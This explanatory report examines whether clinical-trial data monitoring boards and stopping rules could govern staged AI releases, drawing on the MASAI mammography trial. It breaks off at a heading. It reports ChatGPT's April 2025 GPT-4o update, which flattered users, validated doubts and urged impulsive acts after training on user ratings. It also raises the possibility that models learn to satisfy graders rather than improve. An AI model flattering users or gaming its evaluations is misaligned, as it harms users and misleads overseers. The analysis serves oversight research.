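# Interim monitoring and independent pause authority for staged AI releases

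## How trial monitoring boards work and what the analogy proposes

Interim monitoring means reviewing a study's results while the study is still running. Medical researchers have used it since the 1960s. Many large clinical trials now have a monitoring board, a small group of outside experts who review the accumulating data at agreed times and advise whether the trial should continue. Researchers, companies and public officials have argued that AI systems need oversight modelled on that of medicines. One version of this idea would treat the release of an AI model rather like a trial. The developer would give the model to successively larger groups of users (a staged rollout), name in advance the harms to watch for, and accept that an independent body could halt the release if those harms appeared.

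A chatbot with millions of users differs from a pill in obvious ways, so it is unclear how much of the trial design would carry over to AI releases. That depends on what the design does in medicine and what it needs to work.

### Monitoring a randomised trial

Suppose a company has a new drug that may prevent heart attacks. In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance either to a group that takes the drug or to a control group that takes a placebo or the usual treatment. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, illness and everything else, so if one group has far fewer heart attacks, the drug is the likely reason. Before the first patient enrols, the investigators also write down the endpoint, the outcome on which they will judge the trial, such as heart attacks within three years. If they chose it afterwards, they could pick whichever outcome made the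 drug look best. In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what, a precaution called blinding.

Investigators need the control group to detect harm as well as benefit. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, distinguishes two situations. A single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, can be enough to raise suspicion of the drug. But some older patients will have heart attacks whatever they take, at what epidemiologists call the background rate, so investigators can't tell from one patient's file whether the drug caused the heart attack. They need to compare heart attack rates between the two groups to see whether the drug raises the risk.

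A trial of this sort can last for years, and if the drug is killing people, that should be discovered before the trial ends. But the people running the trial are poorly suited to monitoring the comparison themselves, because they have a stake in the result and seeing interim data could change whom they enrol or how they analyse the data. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health recommended giving the accumulating results to a formal committee of outsiders. Federal agencies were the first to use such committees, in large trials of treatments meant to reduce deaths or serious illness. Drug companies used them more widely from the 1990s.

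The FDA calls a monitoring board a data monitoring committee. The trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, usually appoints the members. Most are clinicians in the relevant specialty, and at least one is a statistician. Members may be paid for their board work, but under the guidance they should have no other ongoing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. People known to hold strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable too. The FDA concedes that strict rules can exclude expertise, because the researchers who know a field best have often worked with the companies in it. As of July 2026, the FDA still listed its 2024 guidance as a draft, so the 2006 guidance remained in effect.

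The board works under a written charter that sets out when it will meet, which data it will see, which analyses it will run and what it may recommend. The FDA wants the charter in place before anyone looks at interim results, ideally before the first patient enrols. A statistician independent of the sponsor prepares the comparison between the groups. The board then meets in two sessions. The sponsor can attend the open session, which deals with matters such as recruitment and missing data. In the closed session, the board and the statistician review the comparative results, which the sponsor does not see. The FDA treats these results as confidential even if the report labels the groups only "A" and "B".

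Each planned look at the comparison is an interim analysis. The board may check whether the drug is doing harm, whether it already works so well that withholding it from the control group would be wrong, or whether the trial is so unlikely to succeed that continuing is pointless. A stopping rule, written in advance, specifies what result should end the trial. The FDA expects boards to accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than because of benefit. It also expects them to weigh harm against benefit, since a side effect that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be tolerable in a cancer drug.

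Planning matters because each additional test of the data adds a chance of mistaking a random difference for a real one. Investigators usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5 percent of the time, so a single test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If two treatments are equally good and a board tests the data five times during the trial, planning to stop at the first significant result, the risk of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 percent, according to a table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, which builds on 1977 work by the statistician Pocock. The risk is lower than 25 percent, or five times 5 percent, because each test reuses the data from earlier ones. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the same figure of 14 percent for four interim analyses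 and a final one. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* adds that early results are unstable because they rest on only part of the planned sample. A board that tested the data whenever it felt uneasy would not know how likely it was to stop a harmless drug or endorse a useless one.

### The board recommends and the sponsor decides

Most interim reviews end with a recommendation to continue the trial as designed. If the board is worried, it can stop short of ending the trial and recommend lowering the dose, excluding patients who seem to be at special risk, warning all participants, or pausing enrolment until some uncertainty is resolved.

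These are all recommendations. The FDA guidance states that the sponsor makes the final decision on whether to discontinue a trial. FDA regulations require sponsors to set up a board only for certain emergency research, in which doctors treat patients who cannot give consent.

A sponsor that overrules its board takes a risk. It must investigate certain safety findings from the board as matters it may need to report to the FDA, and the FDA can ask for the board's records after the trial. The sponsor also wants the FDA to approve its drug. Much of the board's influence probably comes from this arrangement, since the board can't order the sponsor to do anything. In American drug trials, the FDA has the power to order a halt, which it calls a clinical hold.

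A board with pause authority could halt an AI release, not just recommend a halt, so it would be stronger than the medical board it copies. Like a trial monitoring board, it would see the data early, but it would also hold a power that medicine leaves to the sponsor and the regulator. Anyone who cites clinical trials as the precedent for such a board therefore needs a different precedent for its power to halt a release.

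### How developers release AI models

AI companies already release models in something like stages. A developer first tests a new model internally to learn what it can do and how it might cause harm. It may then offer a limited preview to selected customers. General access follows, through a consumer app and an interface that other companies use to build products. After that, the developer keeps changing the system, sometimes by releasing a new model and sometimes by making smaller adjustments to the model's training, standing instructions or safety filters. Users may not notice these changes. A few developers also publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

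Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a recent example of the preview stage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model's release because the model could find and exploit software security flaws, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, an early-access programme it later expanded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

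Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* says that companies generally decide for themselves when a model is ready to move from one stage to the next. Some companies have internal checks on that decision. At OpenAI, a committee of the board of directors has authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

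The US government takes part in pre-release testing only if the developer agrees. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, and they help choose the partners who get early access. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

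### A release run as a trial

The parts of the trial design would carry over to an AI release roughly as follows.

1. The developer divides the release into stages, for example a few thousand invited users, then a small percentage of all users, then everyone. It does not move to the next stage without a decision.
2. Before the first stage, the developer and a monitoring board agree on the endpoints and on a list of harm signals. A harm signal is an observation that suggests harm and calls for review, without proving what caused it. They also estimate the background rate of each harm, so that they know how much of it to expect without the new model.
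3. The developer keeps some randomly chosen users on the earlier version, as a holdout group, to stand in for the control group.
4. The developer passes usage data and incident reports to the board, or to a statistician who works for it.
5. The board carries out interim analyses at points fixed in advance and applies a written stopping rule.
6. If the results meet the rule, the board halts the release. Depending on the harm, that could mean admitting no new users or putting the earlier version back for everyone, which is a rollback.
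7. The release resumes only when the developer has met restart criteria, preferably ones that both sides wrote down before anything went wrong.

The fourth step requires more than it may seem to. Trial investigators collect outcomes from every participant because that is the purpose of the trial, but nobody does the equivalent for AI. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information a monitor would want into three kinds: which businesses have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Different parties hold different pieces. The company that hosts a model may know little about what happens inside another firm's recruitment software, and the rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved. When Stein and Dunlop wrote, companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary schemes. The paper also warns that a government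 able to scan people's conversations with chatbots would threaten political freedom, so a board could not ask for all the data.

Interim results are also harder to keep from an AI developer than from a drug company. Somebody else holds the drug company's results, whereas an AI developer runs the servers and will often see the data before any board does.

### Who has proposed medical-style oversight of AI

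The closest early match to this design came from computer security. In *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed four phases of testing for AI tools that defend computer networks. In the first, experts would examine the tool's design and try it on a small scale. The second would be a controlled laboratory test against malicious and harmless software, and the third a large test in a realistic imitation of a working network. In the fourth, the tool would go into real use under continuous monitoring, and its users could recall it if it proved vulnerable or did not work. As a possible placebo, they suggested "honeypots", decoy computers with realistic settings and no defences, to show what happens without the tool. The team had experience of work resembling the first two phases but had not yet completed a pilot in real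 conditions.

After chatbots came into wide public use, the comparison shifted from trials to drug approval. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the British Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on interviews with 20 experts to examine what regulators of general-purpose AI models could learn from the FDA. Its main recommendation was an approval gate that would require developers to show that a model was safe before they could sell it, with third-party audits as part of the evidence. It also called for laws to compel companies to restrict, suspend or retire a model that turned out to be harmful. The institute acknowledged that the comparison is limited because the FDA mostly judges a device for a narrow purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to judge it by. It also noted that compliance is expensive, which favours large companies, and that a regulator that depends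 on industry for its expertise may end up too close to it. *Certified Safe* (2024) argued for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for the most advanced models, citing Carpenter and Ezell's earlier paper "An FDA for AI", but recommended that governments lay a good deal of groundwork first.

Public debate mostly conflates approval with interim monitoring. A regulator deciding on approval judges whether a product is safe before it is sold, using evidence the developer has already gathered. A monitoring board reconsiders that question while people are being exposed, as new evidence comes in. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, called for an approval requirement in October 2026. He said that companies should have to convince a federal regulator that a product is safe before releasing it, and called that the very least AI should have, Entrepreneur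 reported. Such a requirement would do nothing about a harm that appears only after millions of people start using the product, unless the regulator also kept monitoring it after release.

Proposals for health software follow the clinical trial more closely. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) covers language-model features in clinical and research platforms. Because full randomised trials will not always be feasible, it suggests limited rollouts with stopping criteria set beforehand. It also cites a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to let developers update a medical model during a trial, under the trial's supervision. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) sets out four phases, and a tool advances only on evidence. In one phase, the software runs silently in the hospital before any clinician sees its advice. In the last,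 predefined triggers lead to recalibration, suspension or retirement. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of AI systems that predict how a patient's condition will develop, also calls for staged studies with predefined stopping rules before these predictions influence care. All three papers concern medical settings, where hospitals already know how to run trials and patient outcomes are already recorded. They are therefore good evidence that the method can be specified for AI, but weaker evidence that it would suit a general-purpose chatbot.

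The comparison with drug regulation did not last long in Washington. Early in May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, publicly compared a planned system of model review to the FDA. That month Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that drug companies must run trials within a framework set by a regulator, while AI companies test their own products behind closed doors, and that a review with no consequences would not amount to oversight. The draft order would have given the government 90 days with a new model, on a voluntary basis. Trump postponed the signing within hours of the planned ceremony, saying the order could have been a "blocker". Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, argued that the postponement made the analogy untenable, because the FDA's legitimacy depends on its inability to shelve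 its rules whenever they inconvenience a manufacturer. The version Trump signed in June cut the period to 30 days. In July his outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the administration would not require formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

Some developers have asked for more than that. On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for independent audits and for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* noted that such rules would also favour large, well-funded companies like OpenAI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent observers inside AI companies while they train their models. Hassett endorsed the idea, this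 time comparing the observers to bank supervisors, according to Anews' *White House economic adviser downplays market risks from AI safety warnings* (2026).

Anthropic has also drafted something close to a stopping rule. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, a critical account based on reporting by Politico, describes a bill the company proposed to Congress. The government could block a model's release or continued operation only if the model posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department, possibly on salaries paid by the AI companies, would judge whether a model met those conditions, and only a federal court in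 Washington could order the halt. Like a trial's stopping rule, the threshold is set in advance, but it depends on a forecast of catastrophe, whereas a monitoring board counts harms that have already happened to trial participants, often while the numbers are still small.

A government body is not necessarily a disinterested monitor either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, concerns the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an AI safety centre that is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Officials at the centre had recently begun to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

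### What the trial design relies on

Interim monitoring works in medicine under conditions that trial investigators arrange or can usually take for granted:

- There is a control group, so that investigators can tell harm caused by the product from harm that would have happened anyway.
- The endpoint has a definition, fixed in advance, that lets different observers agree on whether it has occurred.
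- Harm shows itself within the study, which means that the detection lag (the time between the start of a harm and the point at which evidence can show it) is shorter than the trial.
- The product stays the same from the first participant to the last, so that all the results are about one thing.
- A stop ends exposure, because participants no longer receive the product once the trial has halted.
- The trial begins in equipoise, that is, with real uncertainty among experts about which of the two options is better.
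- The people who monitor the results have no commercial interest in how they turn out.

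## An AI breast-screening trial with a planned safety check

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial met most of these conditions. Investigators randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) read either with the help of AI or in the usual way. They planned a safety check for when about 80,000 women had enrolled and decided beforehand what result would be bad enough to halt the trial.

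### How the trial worked

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second sometimes finds a cancer that the first missed. But many countries are short of breast radiologists. Most women screened do not have cancer, so if software could reliably identify the low-risk mammograms, one radiologist could read those alone, though a single reader might miss more cancers.

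*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the trial tested this. A program called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on images scoring 8 or more, the program's marks on suspicious areas. They still decided whether to recall a woman for further tests. In the control group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

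The clinic's image archive randomly assigned each mammogram to a group after the radiographer had taken it, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each reading session to decide which group's images to read. Women learned of the trial from their screening invitation and could opt out, but only 127 of the first 80,160 did, so the participants closely matched the ordinary screening population.

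The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and in 20 to 30 percent of them a second look at the earlier mammogram reveals highly suspicious signs. According to the trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial would count as a success if the AI group had at most 20 percent more interval cancers than the control group. This is a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The investigators accepted a margin because the AI would save so much work.

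### The check at 80,000 women

Interval cancers take too long to appear for a safety check, so the investigators used the detection rate, the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women. The local programme normally found about 5. The investigators set the floor at 3 and calculated that they needed 80,000 women for a more than 80 percent chance of showing that the rate in the AI group had not fallen that far. Lång and colleagues write that the study "could be halted" at 3 per 1,000, so a halt was permitted but not required.

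Throughout the trial, the clinic also tracked a cruder signal of harm, the share of women it recalled for further tests. That share had averaged 2.1 percent in the six months before the trial, and a drop below that level might have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

Enrolment passed 80,000 at the end of July 2022. On 12 September the investigators extracted the data and matched the participants against the regional cancer registry. About a week later they had a preliminary result:

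| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The AI group needed 44.3 percent fewer readings, and its detection rate was about twice the floor. The trial continued.

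This was good evidence against the failure the investigators had feared most. Even the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group, 5.4 per 1,000, was far above 3. The result was weaker evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers, because the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes the interim analysis as evidence that detection had not declined, which seems right.

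The floor was low. If the AI group had found 3.5 cancers per 1,000, it would have been above the floor despite finding about 60 fewer cancers than the control group. The investigators would have seen that gap because they had both groups' figures, but the written criterion would not have required them to act.

A higher detection rate also does not always benefit patients. Of the 41 extra cancers in the AI group, 22 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these cancers never make a woman ill, and finding them can lead to surgery she did not need. Lång and colleagues raised this possibility and left it to the later analyses.

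Finally, the check came late, after about three-quarters of the eventual participants had enrolled. A halt in September 2022 would therefore have kept at most about 13,000 more women out of the AI group. An earlier check would have protected more women, but with fewer cancers to count, it would have been less able to distinguish a real fall in detection from chance. A halt would have been easy to carry out, though, because the clinic was still double reading half of its mammograms and could have gone back to double reading all of them.

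### Two more years for the final result

Enrolment ended on 7 December 2022. Swedish women in the general programme attend screening every 18 months to two years, depending on their age, and investigators must wait that long to count interval cancers, which appear between two screenings. The last women to enrol therefore needed follow-up until about the end of 2024. Interval cancers are also rarer than cancers found at screening, so the investigators wanted all 100,000 women for this comparison.

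The final result appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the safety check. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, among 105,934 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading was non-inferior because the top of that interval was just below the margin of 1.20. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University announced the result in *AI support in breast cancer screening* under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts but overstates the statistical evidence.

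The longer follow-up partly answered the worry about needless diagnoses. Screening found 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Gommers and colleagues saw this improvement for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, so the extra detection was not limited to harmless disease. The safety check could not have shown this, because nobody knew in September 2022 which women with clear results would turn out to have cancer.

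A detection rate is a proxy for the outcome that matters, and in MASAI it happened to be consistent with the final result. The investigators had good reason to expect this, because a cancer that a radiologist misses at screening is often diagnosed later as an interval cancer. A board monitoring an AI release would probably have to rely on proxies too, such as complaints in place of lasting harm, with much less evidence about how closely the two are related.

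### Who reviewed the data

MASAI had no separate monitoring board. Its registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, lists "No" for a data monitoring committee. The preliminary analysis was an internal report. Lång and colleagues state that it informed the decision to continue, but they do not name who made that decision. The trial's registered responsible party was Region Skåne, the regional authority.

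The investigators were fairly independent of the company that made the software. Swedish cancer charities and public bodies paid for the trial, and ScreenPoint's acknowledged role was technical support, though one author headed the Norwegian screening programme, which had a research agreement with the company. But the investigators were closely involved in the trial itself. Lång, who led it, and several co-authors worked at the mammography unit where the radiologists read the images, and the team saw the comparison between the groups while women were still enrolling. The FDA's guidance warns against this arrangement. Random assignment by the image archive left the team less room to influence the rest of the trial, and nothing in the published results suggests that it did. The decision to continue was also easy because the detection rate was twice the floor, and the arrangement would have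 mattered more if the rate had been 3.2.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another hospital trial, which does have an independent board. In four South Korean hospitals, the trial tests software that estimates each patient's risk of cardiac arrest within the next 24 hours. Its protocol provides for three interim analyses and requires a review if cardiac arrests rise by more than 50 percent. But it sets no predefined criteria for discontinuing the software, on the grounds that the software runs passively in the background and poses minimal risk, so the board has no written rule for what to recommend after a review. At least one author is affiliated with VUNO, the company that makes the software.

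The Korean trial is also organised much like a staged rollout. All four hospitals began with usual care and then switched to the software one at a time, in random order, an arrangement called a stepped-wedge design. Hospitals that are still waiting serve as a control group for those that have switched. An AI developer could do the same with regions or groups of customers. However, after the last group switches, there is no current comparison for harms that take longer to appear. Kim and colleagues expect results in 2027.

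### What a general-purpose chatbot lacks

MASAI's investigators could write a usable stopping rule because Transpara is used for one task. People use a general-purpose chatbot for homework, programming, medical questions and companionship, and it could cause different harms in each use, so one detection rate can't cover them all. A board could track a separate endpoint for each use, but each added endpoint raises the chance of a false alarm.

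The outcome in MASAI was also easy to count. A pathologist determines from tissue whether a woman has cancer, and a public registry records the case whether or not AI helped find it. No registry exists for people whom a chatbot has persuaded to make a bad financial decision, and observers might well disagree about which cases to count.

The trial could also compare its results with double reading, which was the standard of care and found a roughly known number of cancers. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a search engine, a friend, a professional or nothing at all. Keeping a holdout group on the earlier version provides a baseline, but it can only show whether the new version is worse than the old one, not whether both are harmful.

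Finally, the analysis at 80,000 women tested one known version of the software, Transpara 1.7.0, whereas a chatbot's developer may change it several times during a study of that length. The MASAI team plans to store the trial's mammograms, run later versions of the software on them, and check the new scores against the known outcomes. This works because a mammogram stays the same whatever software reads it, although rerunning the software can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Stored chatbot conversations are harder to reuse because what a user types depends on the chatbot's previous reply.

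Researchers can create some of these conditions for a general-purpose model by restricting it to one job. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that runs on the company's general-purpose Gemini models. AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. The team excluded patients with known pregnancies and mental health complaints, for which nobody had validated the system. A doctor watched every conversation live and had instructions to interrupt if there was an immediate concern that someone might come to harm, the AI caused serious distress, the doctor saw potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. No doctor had to intervene.

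That is reassuring about those 100 conversations, but the sample is small. If 3 percent of conversations called for an interruption, a sample of 100 would still include none about 5 percent of the time. The study also had no control group, and its stopping criteria applied to single conversations, whereas MASAI's applied to the whole trial. A developer with millions of users could not assign a doctor to watch each user's conversations.

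### Trials of AI that keeps learning

MASAI took nearly five years from first enrolment to final result, and few AI products stay the same for that long. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional trials are poorly suited to medical prediction software because a model may be out of date by the time a trial has shown whether it works. They recommend continuous monitoring, with rules for when a worrying signal should lead to a new trial, and designs that borrow from platform trials, in which investigators can add or drop treatments during the trial. A new version of the software could then enter as a new treatment with its own comparison. Fosset and colleagues doubt that this is enough for language models, which may answer the same question differently each time, making it hard for investigators to specify what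 they are testing.

Other researchers would let the software change during the trial. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of guidance and evidence from 2017 to 2025, describes adaptive trials in which developers retrain an algorithm partway through. It notes that an update may put patients at risk before anyone has validated it. Retraining also complicates the interim analysis. If half the data come from the old version and half from the new, the average result can look good even when the new version performs badly.

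Wong and Hsu (2026) make the most detailed proposal for interim review in *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials*. They would have the institutional review board, the ethics committee that approves research on people, review high-risk trials two to four times a year. The board would carry out an expedited review if the model's performance differed by more than 5 percent between demographic groups, or if its sensitivity or specificity fell by more than 10 percent. If the investigators changed the model without approval, the board would suspend enrolment immediately and consider whether participants needed to consent again.

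The numbers are so far untested. Wong and Hsu illustrate the model with a review of a speech-therapy trial of 100 children, and the problems in that example concerned consent and eligibility, not the AI. But their choice of an ethics committee is relevant to where a board's power to halt a release could come from. In their model, the committee can suspend a trial itself, whereas a monitoring board can only recommend suspension. The committee has that power because the research needs its approval, and a company needs no such approval to release a chatbot to the public.

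## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025 and the choice of harm signals

The MASAI investigators assigned women at random and counted cancers. OpenAI also ran a randomised comparison before it updated ChatGPT in April 2025, but that comparison measured how much people liked the new version. People liked the update, and OpenAI released it to everyone. Three days later the company began to withdraw it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy.

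The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2 May post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published in the week of the rollback.

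### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI builds each update by combining many small changes to the model's training. In one stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

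OpenAI then tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that a model answers before any user sees it. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked it.

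The A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, also favoured the update. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates this way. Users preferred the answers of one that staff came to call HH, and they were more likely to come back to it every day.

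The warning came from expert testers, employees who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves. Some reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never recorded that discussion as a test finding.

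OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers than to its testers' unease and launched the update. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, considered this the company's biggest mistake. OpenAI itself called the launch "the wrong call", though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell how much weight their unease deserved.

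### Three days in general use

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday, taking the update from a small test group to all users in about a day. Users began complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

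The late March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test comparing the April update's harm with the March version's would have missed any harm common to both.

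OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is proxy measures or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It added sycophancy tests, planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes. But it published no threshold for any of these signals, so the company still judges whether a warning is serious enough to stop a launch.

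### Liking is not the same as benefit

Random assignment gave OpenAI good reason to think the new version caused the higher approval. But approval was a flawed endpoint, because people can like an answer that is bad for them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic one rated its answers about 9 percent higher and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and 10 percent less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. Another experiment, with 804 people and hypothetical conflicts, produced the same pattern. Participants reported these intentions straight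 after a single conversation, so they are weak evidence of lasting harm. But the experiments show that approval and a plausible harm can rise together, in which case an A/B test of approval will favour the worse version.

Similar evidence comes from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with their own values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

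OpenAI's test was also partly circular, because the company judged the model by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had just used in training. A model trained on such ratings will tend to score well on them, whatever else has changed.

The same A/B test could have measured harm. OpenAI could have asked users in both groups questions like those Cheng and colleagues asked, or searched both groups' conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users' strange emails to Altman had alerted the company's leaders to a problem in March, but that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

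### What makes a good endpoint

An endpoint that can halt a release should be severe enough that people would accept losing the new version because of it. A rise in suicidal crises is severe enough, but irritating flattery probably isn't. The most severe outcomes are usually rare, so detecting a rise in them requires monitoring many users.

Different observers should also be able to count the same cases. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) report in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* that estimates of the share of AI users who do so range from 3 to 70 percent. Their own estimate is 27 percent, and they warn that the underlying sources lack common definitions. A study of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, similarly found that the result depended almost entirely on the definition used. The share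 was 0.21 percent when the researchers counted only conversations in which an identifiable real person sought help for a psychological problem. A board would therefore need to fix both the definition and the software that applies it before a rollout begins, because a change in either could otherwise look like a change in harm.

The harm must also become visible before the rollout ends. HH reached everyone in about a day, which left no time to measure anything that takes longer to appear than complaints. A board can require longer stages or use a proxy that can be measured sooner, as the MASAI team did with its detection rate.

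A harm signal should be one that a developer cannot improve without reducing the harm. Thumbs-up ratings fail this test, and some of OpenAI's later measures may fail it too. In 2025 the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers in sensitive conversations, then used them both to train an update to GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, and to track the model's performance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers on a new set of difficult mental health conversations rose from 27 percent to just under 93 percent. The increase could mean that the model became safer, or that it learned to give the answers the graders wanted.

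Tests by outsiders help show whether newer models have really improved. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of the relevant conversations, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o and two other older models. This suggests that much of the improvement is real, though newer models still handled ambiguous requests poorly, such as requests for creative writing that might be about the user's own suicide. Simulated conversations can't measure how many real people are harmed.

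Finally, the model has to be a plausible cause of the outcome. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential in rated conversations appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released two new models. They did not attribute the rise to the models, because the mix of users who leave feedback may also have changed. A holdout group on an older model would have helped separate these explanations.

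### Comparing the available signals

No signal meets all these requirements, and each can mislead a board in its own way:

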